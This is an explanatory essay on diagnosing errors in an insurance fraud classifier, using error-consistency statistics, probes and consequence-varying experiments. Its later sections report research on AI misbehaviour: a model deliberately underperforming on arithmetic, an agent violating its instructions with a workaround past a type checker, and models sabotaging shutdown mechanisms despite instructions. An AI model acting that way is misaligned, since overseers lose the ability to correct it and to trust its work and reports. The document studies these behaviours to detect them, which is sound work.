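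With the old odds, evidence of fraud of strength 20 gives "genuine" a probability of 0.71. That probability exceeds 0.95 only when the strength is below about 2.6. The model's confidence was above 0.95 on 170 of its 200 errors, so imbalance can explain most of them only if the model detected almost no sign of fraud in those claims.

Unequal training penalties move the classifier's threshold. If developers penalise a false alarm nine times as heavily as a missed fraud, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to flag a claim only when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.9. They may have good reason for this, since a false accusation can drive away an honest customer. The resulting errors reflect consequences that the developers weighed during training. The deployed model needn't represent those consequences, and it would keep the same threshold even if the insurer abolished reviews.

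The retyped claims help in choosing between the explanations, because each explanation makes a prediction about the old form as well as the direction of the errors.

| Explanation | Main direction of errors | Same claims on the old form |
|---|---|---|
| "Policy verified" on every new claim | Frauds passed | Most errors disappear |
| Missing witness box | Honest claims flagged | Most errors disappear |
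| Garbled scans, with drift towards the commonest label | Frauds passed, if most old claims were genuine | Most errors disappear |
| Class imbalance alone | Frauds passed | Errors remain |
| Costly false alarms in training | Frauds passed | Errors remain |
| Avoidance of review | Frauds passed | Errors remain, unless the form affects what the model expects from a review |

The printed words and the garbled scans fit both the direction of the errors and their fall from 200 to 40 after retyping. Class imbalance, training penalties and avoidance of review fit the direction but not the fall, since retyping didn't change the mix of claims, the model's training or the review. Causes can also combine. For example, garbled text weakens the evidence of fraud, so a model trained mostly on genuine claims has little evidence to outweigh the high share of genuine claims in its training data.

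The argument that the model is not trying to avoid review depends on the exception in the table. If the prompt said that reviewers were paying special attention to one of the forms, retyping would have changed the apparent consequences as well as the contents. The insurer can rule this out only if it knows what the model has been told about each form.

The 40 errors that remain may have a different cause from the 160 that disappeared. The insurer should first check whether the 40 were among the original 200, because retyping could have introduced new mistakes. If it has a set of hand-checked claims from before the form changed, it can also check whether a 4% error rate was normal then. Difficult claims would produce some errors on any form, and a second shortcut present on both forms would produce more.

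The direction of these 40 errors also matters. If about half were false alarms, they would look like ordinary mistakes. If all 40 were fraudulent claims passed as genuine, the cause could still be class imbalance, the penalties used in training, another shortcut or avoidance of review. Further grouping is unlikely to settle which, because dividing the errors among five types of claim leaves about eight in each. More retyping can't reveal whether the model passes these claims to avoid a grade, because testing for that requires changing the consequences of the label without changing the claim.

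## Comparing the errors of different models

The insurer can also give the same 1,000 claims to other models. If a model with a different training history makes the same mistakes, the cause is probably something both models share, such as the scanned text. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be the claims model's own training. How much the insurer can learn from either result depends on how the two models differ.

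### Which models to compare

Suppose the claims model's developers started with a general language model, trained it on old claims with settled outcomes, and then trained it further on reviewers' grades. Four comparisons are then possible.

| Comparison model | What stays the same | What changes | Source of an error that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, new seeds | Data, architecture and training method | Random starting weights and order of examples | Chance in one training run |
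| Same data, another architecture | Data and labels | The network's built-in tendencies | The architecture, or chance |
| Another developer's model | The claims, the prompt and probably much public text | Nearly everything else | Anything in the claims model's own history |
| Same model before its last stage of training | Everything up to that stage | The training on grades | The last stage, or chance within it |

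A new architecture also brings new random starting weights, so the developers need several training runs of each design to separate the two effects. The new design also has to differ substantially from the old one. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same data. Random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, made strongly correlated errors on both house prices and photographs. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, made similar errors on the photographs, but these had little in common with the other methods' errors. The researchers also fine-tuned eight language models on financial news and found more widespread correlations, which they attribute to the models' common transformer design. They used small samples and did not try to make the models accurate,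 so the pattern is more informative than the size of the correlations. If the insurer replaces one transformer with another, the new model may not differ much from the old one.

### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how far two models err on the same inputs beyond what their error rates alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, calculate it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that researchers in medicine and psychology use to check whether two people rate the same cases alike. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂, then

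c_obs = share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Kappa is 0 if the models' errors overlap as much as those of independent models would. It is 1 if the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs, and negative if they tend to err on different ones.

The claims model gets 200 of the 1,000 claims wrong. Suppose another developer's model, given the same prompt, gets 150 wrong, and the two models share 130 errors.

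| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claims model right | 780 | 20 |
| Claims model wrong | 70 | 130 |

The observed agreement is (780 + 130) / 1,000 = 0.91. The agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.69. Independent models with these error rates would share about 30 errors and rarely more than 40.

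The highest kappa possible for this pair is 0.83, because the second model makes only 150 errors and so can't share all 200 of the first model's. Two runs of the claims model would reach only about 0.90, because it gets 100 of the claims wrong in only two runs out of ten. It is sensible to compare a retrained copy's kappa with that second figure.

Kappa also rests on the assumption that every claim is equally easy to get wrong. This is false for the new form, where 190 of the claims model's 200 errors are missed frauds. Suppose the second model misses 140 frauds and raises 10 false alarms. If the two models' errors were independent within the 400 or so frauds and within the genuine claims, they would still share about 67 errors, and kappa would be 0.25. A shared tendency to label claims "genuine" can therefore produce a modest kappa even if the models are no more likely than chance to miss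 the same frauds. To remove this effect, the insurer can calculate kappa on the frauds alone. If all 130 shared errors are missed frauds, the result is 0.64, so the shared tendency explains little of the overlap.

Raw agreement is much less useful, especially when both models are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of inputs, simply because both are usually right. At 98% accuracy, independent models agree on about 96% of inputs. That is more than the 91% of claims on which the insurer's two models agree, even though the independent models' errors are unrelated.

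### What people's errors add

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency, measured by kappa, to compare 16 image networks with human observers. Many of the test pictures were deliberately unusual, such as line drawings, silhouettes and the shape–texture conflicts from Geirhos's 2019 study. On these, the networks' errors were more similar to each other than people's were, even when the networks had different architectures. The highest kappa, 0.793, came from two networks of different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On the shape–texture conflicts, the average kappa was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between a standard network and people.

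If the pictures had simply been difficult, people should have failed on many of the same ones. The networks' shared errors must therefore come largely from something the networks have in common. All 16 were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the network design.

The insurer can make the same check by asking other claims handlers to label the claims without seeing the existing labels. If the handlers also pass most of the 130 shared errors as genuine, those claims may be ambiguous or their reference labels may be wrong, despite the earlier label audit. If they don't, the cause is more likely something that affects models but not people.

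Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. They give the example of quicksort and mergesort, which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Similarly, one model could pass a fraudulent claim because the claim contains the words "policy verified", and another could pass it to avoid being graded. This would count as a shared error in kappa.

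### Different wrong answers and probabilities

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right. If there are more than two labels, it counts two models as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers. It also ignores probabilities, so if one model gives "fraudulent" a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, the measure treats them as disagreeing completely.

Goel and colleagues designed chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, to deal with both problems. It uses the same ratio as kappa but redefines the two quantities in it:

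c_obs = average over inputs of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over the options o

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here p₁(o) is the probability the first model gives to option o, and p̄₁ is the average probability it gives to the right answer. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models' answers match when each is sampled from its model's probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the models were independent and each divided the probability it doesn't give to the right answer evenly among the wrong options.

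Suppose two fully confident models take a test with four options per question and are right on the same half of the questions. If they always choose different wrong answers on the other half, error consistency is 1 but CAPA is 0.25. If they always choose the same wrong answer, both measures are 1.

With two labels and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so the insurer's 0.69 would stay the same. Adding probabilities would help only if they were comparable between the models. They probably wouldn't be if only one model wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, since written reasoning can push the final probability close to 1.

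### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied recorded answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose among the wrong options by chance. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

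Random choice is a lenient baseline. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options plausible, so even independent models would tend to choose the same ones. The measure is also useless for the insurer's two labels, because two models that both misclassify a claim must have given it the same label.

In the same study, pairs of models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm after adjustment for other factors, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points on HuggingFace. These effects are small compared with the gap of roughly 30 points between the observed agreement rates and those expected from random choice. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when developer and architecture differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that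 both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so choosing a comparison model from a different company does not guarantee that its errors are independent.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to account for much of this. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests.

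Shared errors also make a second model a poor substitute for human labels. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own and so overrated less accurate models. If the insurer used the second model to check the first, 130 of the 200 errors would pass as correct.

### Correlated errors in numerical answers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

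This figure is less conclusive than it seems, because the outcome enters both models' errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose two forecasters each toss a coin to choose a forecast of 0.4 or 0.6. If half the outcomes are "yes", their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, although their forecasts are unrelated. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need human errors on the same questions, measured in the same way. Stronger evidence of a shared tendency is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

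Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) deal with this problem better in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that require a rough numerical estimate, measured errors in powers of ten, and averaged each model's error on each question over hundreds of answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, but a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated it. Measures less sensitive to these questions gave 0.64 to 0.67.

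Here too, both models' errors are calculated from the same right answer, and every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed the straight-line relationship between error and the size of the right answer, the correlation between the models' errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the data and measure. The same adjustment would reduce the correlation to about zero for two forecasters whose guesses were unrelated. The models therefore share errors that the common right answer can't explain.

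Fortuna and Bertalanič say that the correlation does not identify its cause. Similar training text, the construction of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce it. They checked the answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled. Removing these changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so mistakes in the key are not the main cause of the correlation. Unlike Kim, Garg and colleagues, they could not detect a higher correlation between models of the same family.

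They also tested whether discussion between copies of a model would help. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the team's shared error. The insurer should therefore collect every model's labels before any model sees another's answers, since discussion could create agreement that looks like independent confirmation.

A yes-or-no task is closer to the insurer's case. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked models from four developers 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. In most of these cases they answered "yes" for a feature the script lacked, and about 75 of the errors concerned one feature, religious use. Fukui attributes the pattern to training text shared by all four models. That is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the training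 text. The concentration of errors on one loosely defined feature is also a reason to examine how the database defines religious use.

### Agreement as an estimate of accuracy

In an earlier line of research, mainly on image classifiers, agreement between models served to estimate accuracy on inputs that nobody had labelled. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, built on the discovery that, for many distribution shifts, a network's accuracy on new inputs follows a straight line when plotted against its accuracy on familiar ones. They found that agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line:

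Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new inputs) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar inputs) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new inputs) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar inputs) + b

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that the points fit a line better. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can estimate a and b from agreement and use them to predict accuracy.

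On one set of satellite images, the agreement line had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. It predicts that a network with 60% accuracy on familiar images will have 54.8% accuracy on the new ones. The line through the networks' actual accuracies gives 53.1%, less than two points lower. The method was less reliable on cancer tissue from a new hospital and on photographs from new wildlife cameras. Neither the accuracies nor the agreements followed a line closely there, so an analyst could have noticed the problem from the agreements alone, without labels.

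Later tests have found more limits. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ten methods of predicting accuracy, including agreement, with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions such as added noise but generally failed on natural shifts. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks classified handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the label. When many training labels were wrong and the networks fit every training example, those with higher accuracy on familiar digits had lower accuracy on new ones. Stopping training early made the relationship positive again.

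For the insurer, the method's main weakness is that it assumes models will disagree more as they become less accurate, which models that share errors don't do. The claims model and the second model agree on 91% of the new claims but are only 80% and 85% accurate. Without labels, the high agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

### Errors that depend on the training seed

An error that only the claims model makes could come from something peculiar to that model, such as a goal, but it could also come from chance in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data. Shah and colleagues described the same situation.

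D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, where a model has to use a misleading feature to get the best score in training. Their example is surgical ink around skin lesions that doctors considered cancerous. If the doctors relied on information missing from the photograph, the ink provides evidence that the lesion's appearance doesn't, and every well-trained network should use it. If the lesion's appearance is enough to identify cancer, a network could score just as well without using the ink, and networks trained from different seeds may learn different rules.

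The researchers tested networks for vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In every field, models that differed only in arbitrary training choices had similar scores on familiar data but behaved differently on stress tests, inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. They report that even models identical except for their random seed could learn different shortcuts. An error unique to one model could therefore come from a shortcut. It could also come from an unwanted goal, which Sohl-Dickstein expected to vary between copies of a model if nobody had trained for it.

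Changing the random seed affects a fine-tuned language model less than a network trained from scratch, because every fine-tuned copy starts with the same pretrained weights. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) measured how much variation different random choices introduce. When the copies differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples, or in which tenth of the examples they were trained on, they agreed too often on new inputs for agreement to track accuracy. Only giving each copy different random starting weights in the last layer reliably produced enough variation. On corrupted photographs, accuracy estimates based on agreement had an average percentage error of about 15% with random last layers and 37% with shuffled data.

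If the insurer's developers shuffle the old claims, fine-tune again and get the same errors, those errors may still come from the general language model that both copies started with, rather than from the claims data. To find out, the developers would have to fine-tune a different general model on the same claims.

### What shared and unique errors imply

Each possible cause of the insurer's errors predicts a different pattern across the comparisons.

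| Cause | Retrained with new seeds | Another developer's model | Same model before training on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled scans | Same errors | Mostly the same errors | Same errors |
| Trust in "policy verified", learned from old claims | Mostly the same errors | Few of them, unless the words also persuade this model | Same errors |
| Accident of the seed in the last stage | Different errors | Few of them | Few of them |
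| A tendency that the grades rewarded | Same errors, if the reward reliably produces it | Only if its developer used similar rewards | Few of them |

The second model has never seen the insurer's old claims, so it can't have learned from them that "policy verified" goes with honesty. The 130 shared errors are therefore more likely to come from the new form itself. Any model may be misled by the scanned text or take the printed words at face value. This fits the earlier finding that most of the errors disappeared when staff retyped the claims. The shared errors also make it unlikely that a goal peculiar to the claims model is the main cause.

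Comparing the models' errors doesn't rule out a goal that both models have. Developers often train on overlapping public text and reward their models in similar ways, and some train one model on another's outputs (distillation). If both developers rewarded human approval, both models might have learned to seek good grades. The insurer also gave both models the same prompt, so any description of the grading in it would have reached both. Spiro lists similar training on human feedback, shared data and shared architecture among the possible reasons for correlated forecasts, but did not separate their effects. Goel and colleagues found stronger similarity among instruction-tuned models, which is compatible with a shared goal but could equally come from similar instruction data.

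The 70 errors that only the claims model makes are no better evidence of a goal. Some are probably claims that it gets wrong only occasionally. Others may come from its fine-tuning data, its training seed, or a prompt that suits one model better than the other. Another developer's model differs from it in too many ways for the comparison to separate these causes.

Comparing the model with its own version from before the last stage of training is the best of the four comparisons for that purpose, because it isolates the stage that rewarded good grades. It is most useful for the 40 errors that remained after staff retyped the claims on the old form. If the earlier version makes 38 errors on the retyped claims and shares 35 of them with the final model, kappa is 0.89, and training on grades had little to do with the errors. If the earlier version makes only 12 errors and shares 8, kappa is 0.29,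 and 32 errors appeared during the last stage. Raw agreement would barely distinguish the two cases, at 99.2% and 96.4%.

This comparison is fair only if the earlier version can do the task. A general language model that was not trained to follow instructions might give the wrong label because it doesn't follow the prompt, so the insurer may have to add worked examples to the prompt. The developers must also have saved the earlier version, and an insurer that buys its model from a supplier may not be able to get it.

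If the 32 errors appeared in the last stage, the developers should repeat that stage several times with new seeds. Errors that change from run to run are probably accidents. If the same errors recur, the developers can run the stage again on the same claims but base the reward on whether the model's answers match the settled outcomes, not on the reviewers' grades. If the errors then disappear, the grades caused them. But the grades may have done so only by teaching the model a fixed rule, such as passing every borderline claim, that it would follow even if grading ended.

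## Testing whether the errors serve a purpose

The most direct way to test whether an error serves a purpose is to change the consequences of the label while keeping the insurance claim the same. But a model that can't recognise a fraud will miss it whatever the consequences, so the insurer first needs to know whether its model could have classified the claim correctly.

### Whether the model could have answered correctly

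Shah and colleagues' test of capability requires two models because it compares tuning a model with teaching the task from scratch. Suppose developers fine-tune the claims model on 50 of the checked claims, and its error rate on the other 950 falls from 20% to 6%. They then fine-tune a general model of the same size that was never trained on old claims, using the same 50 examples, and it still gets 25% of the 950 wrong. Fifty examples were evidently too few to teach the task, so the claims model probably had most of the skill already.

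Clearer instructions take less work and leave the model's weights unchanged. Staff could tell the model to disregard printed phrases and judge each claim by its dates, amounts and description of events. They could also change the question, either by asking whether the repair invoice is older than the accident or by showing the model a colleague's verdict and asking whether it is right. If the model's output states that the invoice is older but still labels the claim genuine, the model could identify the decisive fact.

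A model that fails under every phrasing may still be able to answer correctly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it when asked directly. Those models are artificial, but they show that direct questioning can fail to reveal what a model is able or inclined to do.

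A probe looks for the right answer inside the model instead. As a language model processes a claim, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. The simplest kind calculates

P(fraudulent | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations for one claim. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using claims with known labels. Suppose the probe then examines claims that played no part in its training, and calls 150 of the 190 missed frauds fraudulent but only 30 of the 600 or so genuine claims. The activations must contain information that separates most of the missed frauds from honest claims, although the model's labels don't reflect it.

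The probe may have learned to detect fraud by itself, using the activations as little more than a copy of the text. The insurer can check this by training an equally simple classifier on word counts from the same claims. If that classifier also finds about 150 of the frauds, the probe has revealed little about the model. Even a probe that does much better than word counts shows only that the activations contain the information. To learn whether the model's label depends on it, researchers would have to alter the activations along the direction w and see whether the label changes. The model may also hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can't detect, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

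A purposeful error requires some knowledge of this kind. If the model passes a fraudulent claim to avoid a review, it would flag the same claim if there were no review, which it can do only if it can recognise the fraud. A model might also answer "genuine" to avoid reviews of claims it can't judge. Its choice of label would then have a purpose, but the label would be wrong only by chance, and the model would still have to guess if the review were removed.

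Showing that a model can work out the right answer doesn't prove that its errors serve a purpose. Gopher could do its sum but still asked a needless question first. The claims model may likewise detect that an invoice is too old but give more weight to the words "policy verified".

Evidence that an error serves a purpose has to connect the wrong answer to its effects. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives an example. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly answered 385 + 898 under a control prompt. Under a prompt optimised to induce underperformance, it chose 1265 instead of 1283, and in its reasoning it cited a rule that three correct answers would permanently remove its arithmetic abilities. The control answer shows that the model could do the sum, and its reasoning suggests that it answered wrongly to avoid that loss.

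### How much of its ability a model uses

Models often perform below their ability without any sign of a hidden aim. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses its abilities towards the goal in its prompt:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

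A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than random choice. MacDermott and colleagues' measure compares behaviour with a goal but doesn't estimate ability separately, so it can score a clumsy system as less goal-directed than a skilled one that tries no harder.

The difficult part is estimating how well a model would perform if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues used simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. Separately, they asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded how far off it was. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If random towers averaged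 15 cm, the simulated builder's 17.4 cm and the model's 16.8 cm, the score would be the model's 1.8 cm gain over random divided by the simulated builder's 2.4 cm gain, or 0.75.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of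 what its abilities allowed.

The insurer could adapt the method by testing its model separately on reading the form, comparing dates and checking amounts against the policy. If those results implied an accuracy of 95%, the score would be (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.67. The shortfall of a third could come from a shortcut, from reasoning that stops too soon or from avoiding reviews. Everitt and colleagues note that they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, not towards any goal that training may have instilled. Their method also assumes that a model can see how the subtasks fit together and puts more effort into small tasks than into large ones.

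These results come from agents that choose how many steps to take. A classifier that answers at once cannot stop measuring too early, but a language model that reasons before its verdict can, because it can check either two details of a claim or ten.

### Changing what a label brings about

*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts tests of what a model can do with tests of whether it will misbehave. For the insurer, the second kind of test means keeping each claim the same and changing the consequences of its label.

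The insurer gives its model the 1,000 claims on the new form twice. The first time, a note tells the model that a "fraudulent" label will trigger a review of its work. The second time, the note says that the label will not trigger a review. The model makes 200 errors with the first note and 190 with the second, a difference of 10 claims, or 1 percentage point. Treating the two sets of labels as independent samples gives a standard error of

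√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000) = 0.0177

or about 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points.

If the model made most of its 200 errors to avoid the review, removing the review should have eliminated more than 100 of them, lowering the error rate by over 10 points. The interval excludes an effect that large. At its upper end, the review could account for about 45 of the errors, and at its lower end, removing the review would make the model slightly worse. The interval includes zero, so the review may have no influence.

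Both samples contain the same claims, so they are not independent, and comparing them claim by claim is more precise. Suppose 21 claims are wrong only with the first note and 11 only with the second. The difference is still 10 claims, but its interval now runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, so the review could explain at most about 21 errors. The insurer should expect about 32 changes between two runs even with the same note. There are 100 claims that the model gets wrong in two runs out of ten, and each has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32, of being right in one run and wrong in the other. Averaging ten runs with each note would reduce the standard error due to this variation from about 5.7 claims to 1.8.

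An effect too small to explain the 200 errors could still explain many of the 40 that remained after staff retyped the claims, because the first interval includes values up to 45 purposeful errors. The insurer should therefore repeat the test on the retyped claims, where the printed words and garbled text no longer cause most of the errors.

Adding a third note makes the test more informative. It says that a "genuine" label will trigger the review. The possible causes then predict different results:

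| Note | Model relies on features of the form | Model avoids reviews | The word "review" itself sways the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fraudulent" triggers a review | About 200 errors | About 200 errors | Same shift with all three notes |
| "Fraudulent" does not trigger a review | About 200 errors | Fewer missed frauds | Same shift with all three notes |
| "Genuine" triggers a review | About 200 errors | Fewer missed frauds and more false alarms | Same shift with all three notes |

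A null result is weak evidence unless the test could have detected an effect. The insurer can check this by instructing a copy of the model to avoid reviews. If that copy also labels the claims almost identically whichever note is attached, the model may be ignoring the notes. To help confirm this, the insurer can ask it afterwards what the label would have triggered.

The notes change only one consequence, so the test covers only that one. A model that passed doubtful claims because it expected an accusation to hurt customers would behave the same with either of the first two notes. So would a frozen model that had learned a fixed rule from its training on grades to pass every borderline claim.

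### From the written reasoning to an experiment

Model forensics investigates why a model took a concerning action, to distinguish mistakes from misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post that argues for the field, defines a bad action as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the system knew that the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway.

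An error that serves a purpose can still come from misreading instructions. Suppose the claims model takes the description of reviews in its prompt as a hint that the insurer wants fewer of them, and passes doubtful claims for that reason. Its errors then depend on their consequences, but the model is trying to do what it thinks the insurer wants. The post describes a similar misreading by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. In a mathematics test, R1 often took documentation about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform.

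*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the post, describes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses about its behaviour. They then test these hypotheses, mainly by changing the environment. Investigators can't look up the true reason for a model's action, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

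*AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for misaligned agents, uses a method that could make the first step more systematic. For each chain of thought, a judge records whether the agent is aware of a threat, is aware of an opportunity to misbehave, recognises that taking the opportunity would be inappropriate, and explicitly justifies its choice. The benchmark scores these answers separately from the agent's behaviour. The insurer could record whether the model's reasoning mentions the review and which label avoids it. If 150 of the 190 missed frauds came with such remarks, but only a few of the correctly flagged ones did, the insurer would have a good hypothesis to test.

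The case of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the second step works. The researchers asked it to make a small improvement to a software library and commit the result, with a type checker running before every commit. (A type checker looks for code that uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where a number belongs.) The library already contained many type errors, which blocked the commit. Kimi could fix them all or find a workaround that violated its instructions, and it chose a workaround in 13% of runs. In its reasoning, it often remarked that fixing the errors would take a lot of work.

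The researchers turned these remarks into predictions. If Kimi was avoiding work, it should use workarounds less often as the number of type errors fell, and its workaround rate did fall smoothly. That trend is ambiguous by itself, because a longer list of errors is also harder to fix, so a model that tried and failed might show it too. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did, which makes a misunderstanding less likely but doesn't directly test whether Kimi could finish the repairs.

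To investigate misalignment, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would reveal the workaround. A model that knew it was violating the user's wishes might be expected to choose a narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest repair, but Kimi did not. The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that Kimi might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of review or been unwilling to conceal its work.

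Another investigation comes closer to changing consequences while holding content fixed. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, researchers in the MATS training programme, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. Kimi added warnings about this to the email in 65% of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane material.

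They then kept the content the same and changed the recipient. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. That is a range of 77 points, compared with the insurer's 1-point difference. A general tendency to tell the truth would have produced more even rates, and a desire for public accountability should have produced higher rates for the reporter and the regulator. The researchers concluded that the recipient's financial stake mattered.

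Both investigations concern agents that can take several actions. The claims model can't choose the scope of its review or add a warning, so its labels provide less evidence of what information it has. But the method of varying a suspected cause by degrees also applies here. The insurer could tell the model that reviewers check 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of flagged claims. If the model is avoiding reviews, it should miss more frauds as the percentage rises. That trend would be harder to explain as a reaction to one badly worded note.

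### Two disputes over confusion

Researchers disagree about how much an experiment has shown when a change to the prompt removes the behaviour. The best-known example concerns models that interfere with their own shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports over 100,000 trials by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, with thirteen language models. The models had to complete a simple task that a shutdown mechanism could interrupt. Some, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism. Some models sabotaged it in up to 97% of trials even when the prompt explicitly told them not to interfere.

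Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, studied a similar environment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems and then learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. When Gemini was warned that this might happen and told to comply, it immediately requested the next problem in 84% of 1,000 runs. In some of the other 16%, it only looked around the file system, so not all of those runs were attempts at sabotage. Compliance rose to 100% when the researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace Gemini. The researchers attributed the original behaviour to ambiguous instructions about which goal came first, and found little evidence of a drive to survive.

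Critics replied that a motive may still be present when an explicit instruction overrides it. On this view, Gemini could infer that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but the clearer instruction outweighed that consideration. The DeepMind researchers distinguished resisting shutdown to finish the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and said that their results did not support the second. Their critics considered the first worrying enough, because almost any task is easier to finish if the system stays on. The two groups also worded their instructions differently. Palisade's clarifications reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when the DeepMind researchers tested those clarifications, they also found them less effective than their own wording.

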